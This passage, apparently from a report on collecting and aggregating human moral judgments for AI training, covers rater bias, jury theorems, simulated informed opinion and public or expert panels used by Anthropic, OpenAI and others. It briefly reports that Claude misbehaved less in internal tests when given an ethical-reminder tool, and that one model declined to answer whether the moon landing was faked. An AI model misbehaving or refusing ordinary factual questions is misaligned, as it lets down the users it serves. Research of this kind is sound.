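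Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described a similar problem in economics in their 1956 general theory of the second best. They showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting all the others isn't necessarily the next best option. A common example is a monopoly that pollutes a river. It produces less than competing firms would, so it also pollutes less. Breaking it up without controlling pollution would fix one fault but could leave people worse off.

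The theory shows that partial improvement can fail, but not that it usually does. Suppose many raters each have two independent errors, and each error is equally likely to be +20 or -20. About half the raters start with no total error, and the rest are 40 points from the ideal verdict. Correcting one error leaves everyone 20 points away, so the average distance stays the same but the largest falls from 40 to 20. Raters on the same project are less likely to have such varied errors, because the developer may have left the same fact out of everyone's file.

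A developer could look for opposing errors by recruiting people with and without a grievance against the hospital and telling half of each group about the father's wishes. If the averages matched the table, she would learn that the two errors had been cancelling each other out. If she could recruit only aggrieved people, she would see average scores of 60 without the fact and 80 with it, and might mistakenly trust the better-informed group.

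On the constitutive reading, the uncorrected rater's 60 has no authority even though it matches the ideal verdict. Meeting three of the four conditions doesn't give a judge three quarters of the authority. The developer can still use the rater's label to predict a qualified judge's response, but she can't assume that correcting one fault improves the prediction. To check whether it does, she would need at least a few people who meet all the conditions, or good independent evidence of how such people respond.

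On the evidential reading, the developer can also use moral arguments and undisputed cases. Suppose she adds facts to cases whose answers hardly anyone disputes, and the ratings move away from those answers. The new facts have probably exposed a bias that didn't show when the raters knew less, and she should deal with it before giving raters fuller files on other cases.

### Counting people as they are

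The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) sets out a serious problem with avoiding these difficulties by basing right and wrong on people's actual responses. If an act is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it, you can't be mistaken about what is wrong for you, so you can't make moral progress and reflection is pointless. If the majority's disapproval set the standard, the majority would be infallible instead, even in a town that torments captives for fun.

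The democratic case for actual responses is that people may be entitled to a say in how a widely used system behaves because they have to live with the results. They don't have to be infallible to have that say, just as citizens may vote without first proving that they are wise. Coyne calls this role "authority."

Manne and Sobel (2014), discussing Enoch's later book *Taking Morality Seriously*, contrast disagreements about facts with differences in preference, which helps show where this argument is strongest. If I know the way to grandmother's house and you don't, it seems I needn't agree to flip a coin over which road to take. If we merely have different preferences, an impartial compromise is usually appropriate. How formal a chatbot should sound is mostly a matter of preference, so it makes sense to count everyone's answer equally. Whether patients often recover from a severe stroke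 is a question of fact, and a doctor's answer should count for more than a layperson's.

The nurse's lie is harder to classify. Even if there is a right answer, the daughter and the colleague may each sincerely claim to know it, and others may have no agreed method of telling who does. A vote can then be a fair way to choose a policy, even if it can't establish the truth. It also limits the power of whoever would otherwise select the judges. A company that excludes "uninformed" or "biased" raters may exclude people whose views it finds inconvenient, perhaps without noticing.

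Someone who counts actual responses still has to set some conditions. If a rater misreads the question or clicks the wrong button, counting her label does not respect her opinion. The developer can fix the page or let her correct the mistake. Either fix only ensures that the label records the view she already has, unlike giving her survival rates in the hope that she will change her mind.

The democratic argument is also a poor defence of early rating projects. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters partly because they agreed with its researchers, so the raters would not have represented the people who later used the model even if OpenAI had left their responses uncorrected.

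Representation does not solve every problem either. A democrat who objects to the town's treatment of its captives can insist that the captives vote too, but if they are few, they will be outvoted. To protect them, she needs limits on what a majority may decide, and she can't justify those limits just by counting the town's responses again.

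## Combining, filtering and reweighting many judgments

A developer may count everyone's responses for the sake of accuracy rather than democracy, because an average of many flawed judgments can be more accurate than most of the judgments in it. If so, a group of raters might come close to meeting an idealization condition that every member fails.

### What averaging removes

Suppose raters score the harm of the nurse's lie from 0 to 100. We can write rater *i*'s score as

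$$x_i = v + b + e_i$$

Here *v* is the verdict a qualified judge would give, *b* is a bias that all the raters share, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the rater's own deviation. These deviations average zero across raters and have a standard deviation of *s*. If they are independent of one another, the expected squared error of the average of *n* scores is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Let *v* be 60, *b* be 8 and *s* be 20. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 21.5 points for one rater, 12 for the average of five, and 8.2 for the average of a hundred. No number of raters brings it below 8.

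The developer can't see this limit in her data. If she calculated a margin of error from the spread of a hundred raters' scores, it would be about 4 points either way. Their average tends to fall near 68, so the range around it would include 60 only about 2% of the time.

Raters' deviations may also be correlated, for instance because one company trained them all. If the correlation between any two raters is *ρ*, then *n* raters carry as much information as this many independent ones:

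$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters count as about nine independent ones, and the typical error rises from 8.2 to 10.4. Even a million raters would count as fewer than ten. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to raters who work in separate groups, such as the staff of different vendors, and calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 count as about 48. The same thousand in groups of 20 would count as about 345, so a developer can gain more by recruiting from new places than by hiring more people from the same ones. However, nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters of language models. Recruiting more widely leaves *b* unchanged if people everywhere share the bias.

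### Which failures cancel

Most of the conditions for a qualified judge can fail in ways that differ from rater to rater and in ways that affect everyone.

| Condition | Failures that tend to cancel | Failures that remain in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Raters overlook different lines of the file | The file omits the father's wish for the truth |
| Impartiality | Some raters favour nurses and others favour families | Nearly everyone undervalues the same group of patients |
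| Normal state | One rater is irritable and another is cheerful | The whole team has read about abuse for months |
| Independence from wording | Half the raters read "deceive" and half read "spare" | Everyone reads "deceive" |
| Reflection | Hurried raters make different slips | Nobody has time to think of the less obvious objection |

The failures in the middle column cancel only if they are equally strong in both directions. If half the raters side with the nurse and score the lie 10 points too low, while the rest side with the family and score it 30 points too high, the average is 10 points too high. Likewise, using two wordings gives the right answer only if that answer lies midway between the two averages.

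Averaging verdicts also doesn't combine the knowledge behind them. Suppose half the raters know that the father always wanted the truth, and the other half know that he was clear-headed enough to understand it. Someone who knew both facts might condemn the lie severely even though hardly anyone in either half did.

### If qualified judges would disagree

The error formula assumes there is one correct verdict. If qualified judges would disagree, as Brandt and Carson thought they might, we could let *v* stand for the average of their scores. But if some would say 20 and the others 90, none of them would give the average as their verdict.

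A developer could try to estimate the split instead, but then individual errors no longer cancel. Suppose 80% of qualified judges would condemn the lie, and each rater has a 20% chance of giving the opposite of the verdict she would give if qualified. The share of raters who condemn it will be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Adding raters would only make the estimate of 68% more precise. To work back to 80%, the developer would need to know the error rate.

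The distortion is worse when some groups make more errors than others. *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* reports that ill-informed people answer survey questions more randomly than well-informed people, so a small, well-informed group can have a large effect on the totals. Because well-informed people tend to be affluent, polls can overstate support for conservative economic policies.

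The same could happen with raters. Suppose 70 out of 100 would condemn the nurse's lie if they knew the facts, and 30 would excuse it. If only the 30 know the facts and the other 70 answer at random, all of the 30 and about 35 of the 70 will excuse the lie, which makes about 65 in total. The random answers split evenly, so the informed minority decides the result, even though most raters would disagree with it if they knew the facts.

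### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, *p* is greater than one half, and the voters' chances of being right are independent. With an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

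$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 101, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, a majority of 101 voters is right only 2% of the time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it is hard to satisfy the independence and competence premises at once. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes can still be correlated because they heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. We can restore independence by considering only cases in which all these shared influences are the same. But then voters must be right more than half the time under every set of influences,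 including misleading ones. Raters who are right about most lies may still be mostly wrong about the nurse's lie if their file omits the father's wishes.

A later version of the theorem allows for misleading evidence. It requires only that voters' chance of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups still do better, but their reliability cannot exceed the probability that the shared circumstances favour the right answer plus half the probability that they favour neither. If 75% of a developer's case files point raters towards the right verdict, 15% mislead them and 10% do neither, the majority verdict of even an enormous group will be right only 80% of the time.

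Adding less competent voters can also make a group less accurate. A rater who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two others who are each right 60% of the time, because the majority is right only 79% of the time. According to the encyclopedia, however, we often don't know who is competent, and signs of competence such as a degree may mislead us.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* describes the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption of all jury theorems. Someone who accepts the constitutive reading can make this assumption, since how qualified judges would respond does not depend on how a particular group of raters votes. The theorem is no use to someone who thinks the raters' own majority makes the lie wrong, because on that view the majority could not be mistaken.

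### Simulating informed opinion

Political scientists have tried to remove a shared bias by estimating what people would say if they knew more. Althaus argues in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) that polls often fail to represent what the public wants, because most people know little about politics and some groups know much less than others. In a 1992 survey of Americans, only a quarter could name the Speaker of the House, and only about half knew that the Republican Party was more eager than the Democrats to cut government services. Some scholars had thought such ignorance mattered little because individual errors cancel out. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro concluded that the public's collective view of how many missiles nuclear deterrence requires should be as sensible as its view of prayer in schools.

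Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, explains how Althaus's simulation works:

1. Researchers ask people for their opinions and their background, such as age, income, religion and party, and give them a short test of political knowledge.
2. They fit a statistical model that predicts each opinion from a person's test score and background.
3. For each person, they raise the score to the maximum, leave everything else unchanged, and calculate how likely she would then be to hold the opinion.
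4. They average these probabilities and compare the result with what people actually said.

The prediction for a poor, religious, rural woman depends on how opinions differ between more and less informed people with a similar background. The method therefore does not simply replace everyone's opinions with those of the best-informed people, who are richer and better educated than average.

Althaus found that the simulated public was less conservative than the real one about the environment and equal rights, but more conservative about morality and the limits of government. Individual predictions changed by an average of 12.8 percentage points across all questions, 14.6 on abortion and 12.3 on gay rights. The overall results changed by 6.5 points, because individual changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. In a 1996 study of six American presidential elections, Larry Bartels estimated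 that Democrats did almost two points better, and incumbents almost five, than they would have with fully informed voters, but that the same candidates would have won. Similar simulations suggest a different result in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

The results depend on which traits the researcher leaves unchanged. Ahlstrom-Vij simulated an informed vote on Britain's membership of the European Union, using a 2017 survey with six knowledge questions. Support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. It rose to 55.7% when he left party and union membership out of the model, but only to 51.9% when he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes. The largest increase was two and a half times the smallest. No statistical test can settle which model is right, because the choice depends partly on whether we think someone would still be the same political person if she became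 less authoritarian.

The method also assumes that when people with the same background differ in knowledge, they don't differ in some other way that affects their opinions. David Estlund objects that education may come with biases that nobody has measured. The same may be true of knowledge, since people who enjoy following politics may have unusual views for reasons other than what they know.

Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, identifies another weakness. Specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the budget goes to foreign aid, affect people's political judgments in ways that tests of general knowledge don't capture well. He used randomized experiments as well as ordinary surveys, so his evidence doesn't depend only on comparing people who already know different amounts.

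### Whether moral ratings could be treated this way

A developer who wants to know how the father's wishes affect raters can just tell half of them, as Gilens's experiments suggest. Simulation is more useful for things she can't hand out, such as the experience of caring for someone who is dying. Suppose 1,000 raters judge the nurse's lie:

| Raters | Number | Share who condemn the lie |
|---|---|---|
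| Under 40, have cared for a dying person | 60 | 60% |
| Under 40, have not | 540 | 40% |
| 40 or over, have cared for a dying person | 200 | 50% |
| 40 or over, have not | 200 | 45% |

Overall, about 44% of raters condemn the lie. If the developer keeps only the experienced raters, the figure is 52%, but most of those raters are over 40, unlike the full group. If she instead assigns everyone in the full group the rate for experienced raters of their own age, the figure is 56%.

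That figure depends heavily on 60 young people, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way, and the developer can't be sure that an experienced public would condemn the lie. The 60 may also have become carers because they were close to their parents, and that closeness, rather than their experience, may explain their verdicts. Adding more background traits to the model would help with this but would require more people. Ahlstrom-Vij's main model estimates 67 quantities, so a common rule of thumb calls for at least 670 respondents. Early projects with 30 or 40 raters could not have supported such a model, however many labels each rater produced.

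Information is the easiest condition to simulate because a test of facts has correct answers that people with different moral views can accept. The developer could also record which raters have a grievance against a hospital and predict what they would say without one. Prejudice is harder to handle. The developer could measure racist beliefs, as Sap and colleagues did, and set everyone's score to the minimum, but she would need a moral argument that such beliefs are defects in a judge and not just part of the judge's outlook.

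A simulation can estimate what raters would say if they knew as much as the best-informed people in the sample, but extrapolating from there to Firth's omniscient observer would be guesswork.

Ahlstrom-Vij would let such simulations decide elections. He argues that our informed preferences are our real ones, since someone who supports a policy because of a false belief will later regret acting against what she wanted. This argument seems to apply to a rater who excuses the lie because she wrongly thinks the father wanted comfort. It is less convincing when the simulation changes her experience, because caring for a dying parent may give her new values instead of revealing the ones she already had. If her label is supposed to have authority in Coyne's sense, she could reasonably object that the developer counted a verdict she never gave.

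### Dropping or reweighting raters

A simpler method is to drop raters who seem unreliable. By the error formula, this helps little in a large group. With a hundred raters, *b* of 8 and *s* of 20, the expected squared error is 68, and individual deviations contribute only 4 of it. If dropping the more erratic half reduced *s* to 10, that contribution would fall to 2. But if dropping them also increased the shared bias *b* from 8 to 9, the total would rise to 83.

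Filtering can easily change the bias that raters share. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters saw more harm, so dropping the other half would raise the average harm score by about 6.6 points and flip some majority labels. Neither the new average nor the new labels would necessarily be closer to a qualified judge's verdict. Inconsistency is also widespread. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical PluriHarms rater was inconsistent on 36.7% of the similar pairs she judged.

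Filtering raters by agreement can also remove a minority view. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters think merciful lies are wrong, 30 think they are acceptable, and each rater clicks the answer that matches her own view 90% of the time. On test questions about such lies, the 70 will agree with the majority view about 90% of the time and the 30 about 10% of the time. A company that drops anyone who agrees less than 50% of the time will lose nearly all of the 30, although they were just as careful as the others.

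Repeated questions are a fairer test because they compare each rater with herself. Raters in both groups would give the same answer twice about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who clicked at random. But as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, consistency checks can't reveal that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The developer would have to ask them how they understood the word.

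Weighting lets a developer count unreliable raters for less without dropping them. If a question has two answers that are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and raters' errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *p* is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. Two of the weaker raters together cannot outvote the stronger one, so weighting avoids the loss of accuracy in the majority vote of three. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

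But the developer needs to know *p*, and she can estimate it directly only from questions with known answers. For moral questions, she would again have to use undisputed cases and hope the results carry over to merciful lies. If she instead treats the majority's answers as correct, raters who hold the minority view will get low or even negative weights.

She could also train a model on the disagreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mention jury learning, which keeps dissenting raters' perspectives instead of reducing them to a majority label. They also mention work by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved each rater's perspective could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. Such a model could predict that 30% of raters would excuse the lie, but not whether they are mistaken. To get some evidence on that, she could again tell a random half of the raters what the father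 wanted. If the share who excuse the lie falls to 10% among them, many of the 30% probably lacked that fact. If it stays near 30%, ignorance of his wishes doesn't explain their view, and dropping their judgments would mean rejecting that view for some other reason.

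## Deliberative and expert panels

Averaging and reweighting start from labels that people have already produced. A developer could instead work to collect better judgments from the start, by giving people more time and other people's opinions to consider, or by choosing people who have thought about moral questions for years. Some projects of this kind have used the resulting judgments to train a model, while others have used them only to advise its developers.

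### A constitution from public votes

In constitutional AI, a model compares answers by applying written principles, so whoever writes the principles strongly influences the labels. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, in which members of the public supplied the principles.

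A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers turned away people who had never read about generative AI or talked about it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They did not debate. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one, but there was no minimum time. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements.

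The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, A with 708 people and B with 386. Each statement *s* then received a score for what Polis calls group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

Suppose 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree that a chatbot should never defend a lie. Overall support is 83%, but the score is 0.57. A statement that 75% of A and 97% of B accept also has 83% support overall but scores 0.73. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would qualify. The researchers chose that cutoff because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was already using.

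*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection, since a majority can't get a statement included if one of the groups mostly rejects it. But it protects only groups that show up in the voting patterns. If 5% of the people in each group had cared for a dying parent, and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

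The researchers reworded the chosen statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored about equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found little difference between them. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer contested factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

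On political questions, the public's model gave answers 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an unbiased assistant, and a chatbot that meets that request won't repeat their views. So a developer can't learn how people think a chatbot should behave just by collecting their opinions on the issues.

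These tests do not show whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how far such a model follows each principle. Participants voted on each statement separately, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The public constitution includes principles favouring both friendly and honest responses. If the nurse asks whether she did wrong, a friendly answer may differ from an honest one, and participants did not vote on which principle should take priority.

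### Early experiments with discussion

Several other projects from 2023 and 2024 did more to encourage thought or discussion. Google DeepMind's STELA project held group discussions of sample chatbot answers with people from communities that developers in the United States rarely consult, and drew rules from what they said. Meta ran its community forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and advised the company through surveys.

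For moral graph elicitation, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how it should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The chatbot worked back from each person's opinion to what they thought someone in that position should pay attention to. Other participants then judged whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser. The result is a map of values, from less wise to wiser, that a developer could use to train a model. In the nurse's case, one value might be sparing people pain, and another finding out what a dying person wants to know.

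DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a language model that mediates between people who disagree. Each member of a small group in Britain wrote an opinion in private. The model drafted statements the group might accept, the members ranked and criticized them, and the model revised them. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and they ended up less divided. The statements recorded what the group could agree on and were not used to train a chatbot to give moral advice.

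### Public input on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI later asked people to judge answers instead of principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and added their own. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to represent different realistic opinions.

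A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, so the study produced between 30,000 and 120,000 preference labels. OpenAI wanted to compare these with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, rather than simply use them as labels. It had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

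The 80% agreement rate is hard to interpret because the ranking model had already learned from human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. The model might have agreed with people fairly often even if the Spec had contained different rules. OpenAI could check by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence about the rules.

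To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI had a language model look for patterns and test possible amendments, and separately had a researcher read people's responses and draft changes. The researcher was slower but noticed things the automated method missed. For one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognize an indirect hint of suicidal intent. Company staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

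The study was therefore advisory, although adopted changes could eventually affect training. It followed pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which OpenAI mentions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment as one way the company is investing in public feedback.

### Outside advisers on Claude's constitution

Anthropic had external reviewers for the constitution it published in January 2026, but did not hold a public vote on it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank the reviewers and say the document plays a crucial role in training. The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen reviewers, including the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, a California judge and a Vatican official. Zittrain pointed out that Anthropic openly says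 the document is not a constitution in the legal sense, which would draw its authority from the governed.

A few reviewers can still notice things that a large survey might miss. In W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Amanda Askell, the document's main author, recalls someone pointing out that Claude tends to avoid religion when it discusses grief. Many religious people would find it helpful if a chatbot acknowledged that their tradition might matter to them, and the daughter in the nurse's case might be one of them. A rater comparing two secular answers to her would not be prompted to mention that both leave religion out.

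Anthropic has since consulted more widely. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes meetings with around 15 religious thinkers in late March 2026. One was reached by email and another through a friend of a friend. A meeting in April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Anthropic says in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it has talked with more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and that it hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution, Claude's training and the choice of behaviours to test.

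In one conversation, scholars of character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. This gave Anthropic an idea it could test without the scholars having to agree on any verdict. The company gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests when the tool was part of its decision process. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing.

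### What a moral expert would know

The reviewers of Claude's constitution could be experts in different senses. A hospice chaplain may know what dying people usually want to hear. A philosopher may know the arguments about lying and notice when someone uses a bad one. A third person may judge correctly more often than most of us without being able to say how. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, also separates understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and a person who understands them well may still act on them badly.

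The ability to reach reliable verdicts would be the most useful kind of expertise for a developer, and the hardest to verify. We can judge a surgeon by whether patients recover, but no later event shows who was right about the nurse's lie. Training in philosophy also doesn't stop the order in which people see cases from affecting their verdicts. Skill in reasoning is easier to examine, because we can check whether someone noticed the father's wishes and explained why they matter.

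In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested skill in moral judgment. They compare moral judgment to arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. So besides reaching an overall judgment, respondents had to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, and say what else they would need to know.

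The second of their two experiments used 12 new everyday dilemmas between people. Twelve moral philosophers from university departments, 22 people from Prolific and six language models that newer ones have since replaced answered them. For each dilemma, the researchers picked the best answer from a philosopher and the best from a layperson. Then 586 other people from Prolific compared pairs of answers on each of the five skills.

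The philosophers did no better than the lay respondents on any of them. For reaching clear conclusions, the philosophers' estimated Bradley–Terry score was higher than any model's and 0.10 above the lay respondents', but that difference corresponds to only a 52.5% chance of beating a lay answer and was not statistically significant.

Two features of the study weaken this evidence against moral expertise. Lay people judged the answers, and they may have missed any subtle considerations that only philosophers notice. The selection also favoured the lay group, because the researchers chose from an average of five or six lay answers per case but only three philosophers' answers. The study therefore compared good answers from each group, not typical ones. A developer could still use the result, because it suggests that the best of several lay answers can match a philosopher's in the public's judgment.

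The judges also agreed with one another only moderately. On average, 73% of them sided with the majority on a comparison. With eight or nine judges per comparison, choosing at random would produce about 64%, because random votes rarely split evenly. Kilov and colleagues confirm that the agreement was better than chance, but the judgments were still noisy enough that they could hide a small difference between the groups. The 73% figure doesn't measure agreement among the philosophers, because the judges saw only one philosopher's answer for each case.

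MoReBench, a set of tests published in 2025, instead pairs 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria that philosophers think good reasoning should meet. For the nurse's question, one criterion might be that the answer mentions what the father would have wanted, and another that it doesn't accuse the nurse of cruelty without evidence. Philosophers who disagree about the lie could accept both criteria, and answers A and B could both score well.

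Snoswell and colleagues argue that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct answer to compare a model's verdict with, which is a reason to prefer this approach. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' or experts' judgments, and only 10 checked whether a verdict was within the range of reasonable ones.

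Criteria can still favour one side. If a rubric gives three points for valuing honesty and one for valuing comfort, an answer that excuses a lie starts at a disadvantage. The choice of points therefore needs as much justification as a verdict.

### How the designs compare

The table rates how much each design did to help its participants meet four conditions for a qualified judge. "Much" means the condition was a main purpose of the design, "some" means the organizers took useful steps towards it, and "little" means they mostly left it to chance. The ratings cover only the designs because none of these projects measured whether its participants became better moral judges.

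| Design | Information | Impartiality | Normal conditions | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| STELA | Some | Some | Little | Some |
| Meta's community forums | Much | Some | Some | Much |
| Moral graph elicitation | Some | Some | Little | Much |
| Habermas Machine | Some | Some | Little | Much |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Some | Some | Little | Some |
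| Anthropic's outside advisers | Much | Little | Little | Much |
| Kilov and colleagues' philosophers | Little | Some | Little | Much |

The philosophers score low on information because they could say which facts were missing but couldn't obtain them. Anthropic's advisers score low on impartiality because the company invited them. That score doesn't mean that any of them was biased. No design gets "much" for impartiality. Mixing people with different interests can make a panel's conclusions fairer, but it doesn't require any member to set her own interests aside, as an impartial spectator or someone behind a veil of ignorance must.

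Normal conditions get the least attention. An organizer could apply the irrelevant-factor test by telling half of the panels that the nurse "deceived" the father and the other half that she "spared" him.

Testing wording with discussion panels would take more panels than a researcher might expect, because people who have talked to each other no longer give independent opinions. If the correlation between members' final verdicts is 0.5, a group of ten provides as much information as 1.8 independent people, and a hundred people in ten such groups provide as much as about 18. An ordinary survey of 50 people could therefore test wording more precisely than a hundred people in discussion groups.

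### Who sets the agenda

Organizers can influence a panel before anyone speaks, since they choose the questions and write the briefing. In the extended version of *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov and colleagues list ways writers highlight the moral features of a case. They keep the details that obviously matter and drop the rest, use loaded verbs such as "lie" or "save", and end with a forced choice. Organizers who ask a panel "Should the nurse have lied to her dying patient?" have already decided for it that she lied and that the lie is the issue. Someone who read a full account of the shift might think the hospital was more at fault for leaving one nurse to deal with a grieving family.

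The public constitution had a similar weakness. The researchers supplied 21 opening statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think these made little difference, since only the first voters were especially likely to see them. But the first voters wrote statements that later voters saw, so the influence could have spread. Running the process twice with different opening statements would show whether it did.

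A panel's agenda can also serve a purpose other than the stated one. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values*, the New York Times reported that Anthropic met with religious thinkers both to get help with Claude's moral character and to convince them to take seriously the possibility that AI systems are conscious. If the report is correct, Anthropic was trying to change its advisers' views while asking for their advice.

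The best protection is to let participants change the agenda. Polis does this by accepting new statements, though moderators can remove them. OpenAI's participants could write new criteria but not new prompts, and OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped their feedback.

### What happens when people talk

Discussion also has dangers. A confident doctor on a panel about the nurse's lie might speak for half the session, and a bereaved relative might decide not to contradict him. When most members of a group already lean one way, discussion often moves them further in that direction, because they hear more arguments for their side.

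Written contributions reduce the first danger. Nobody can interrupt on Polis, and members of a Habermas Machine group write before they see anyone else's view. But the daughter then can't ask the colleague directly whether she would have wanted to know. A good human facilitator may reduce the danger and still allow such questions, but costs more.

The reduced division in the Habermas Machine groups suggests that structured exchange need not push people apart. It doesn't show that the groups moved towards a better answer, since a group can also converge by dropping the consideration that divided it. Huang and colleagues also report low polarization, but their participants never held a discussion, so the result isn't evidence about discussion. They measured polarization as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed with a statement and the share who disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score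 a statement would get if 80% of people agreed with it and 5% disagreed.

General wording may explain much of that agreement. Almost everyone can accept that a chatbot should be respectful, just as everyone, Hume noticed, praises virtue. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses the PRISM ratings and concludes that the pursuit of a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus", and that people openly disagree about matters such as how human a chatbot should seem.

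### Whose panel it is

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate most opinions to within about 3 percentage points if it is representative. The filter for familiarity with AI may have mattered more than the sample size. Huang and colleagues defend the filter by citing a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. By that measure, it could have excluded up to about two fifths of the population, although some people who had not heard of ChatGPT may have known about generative AI anyway.

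A dozen invited reviewers can represent only themselves. That is a serious defect if they are supposed to have authority in Coyne's sense, but a minor one if their job is to find mistakes, because a reviewer doesn't need to be typical to notice a problem, such as how Claude talks about grief.

For that job, the greater risk is that all the reviewers overlook the same things. Kilov and colleagues recruited philosophers through their own professional networks and looked for expertise in analytic moral philosophy. Such people may share habits, such as treating a case as a conflict between principles when a nurse would see it as a question about a relationship. Adding clergy, nurses and patients could correct this if their habits differ, but adding more philosophers of the same kind would not. Askell says she would like to include the major religious and political groups in the United States,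 and then other countries.

Outside advice can also lend a company credibility without limiting what it does. Scientific American reports the charge of "ethics washing" and a reply from Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who took part. He thinks Anthropic is sincere, and that religious thinkers would quickly have noticed if it weren't. But he also recalls people asking what they were supposed to do with the information. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, suggests looking at what companies do and at their incentives instead of judging their sincerity. The useful evidence would then be a list of the advisers' recommendations, with the company's response to each. OpenAI comes closer to this than Anthropic, since it published its participants' responses and described which kinds of proposals it had set aside.

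A fair procedure may persuade people to accept a result they disagree with. Huang and colleagues rely on this idea, which they take from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. The moral graph study provides some evidence for it, since 89% of participants thought the final map of values was fair even if their own values had not come out as the wisest. But those participants had all taken part in the process, and the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots may not feel the same about one they had never heard of.

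### From considered judgments to general principles
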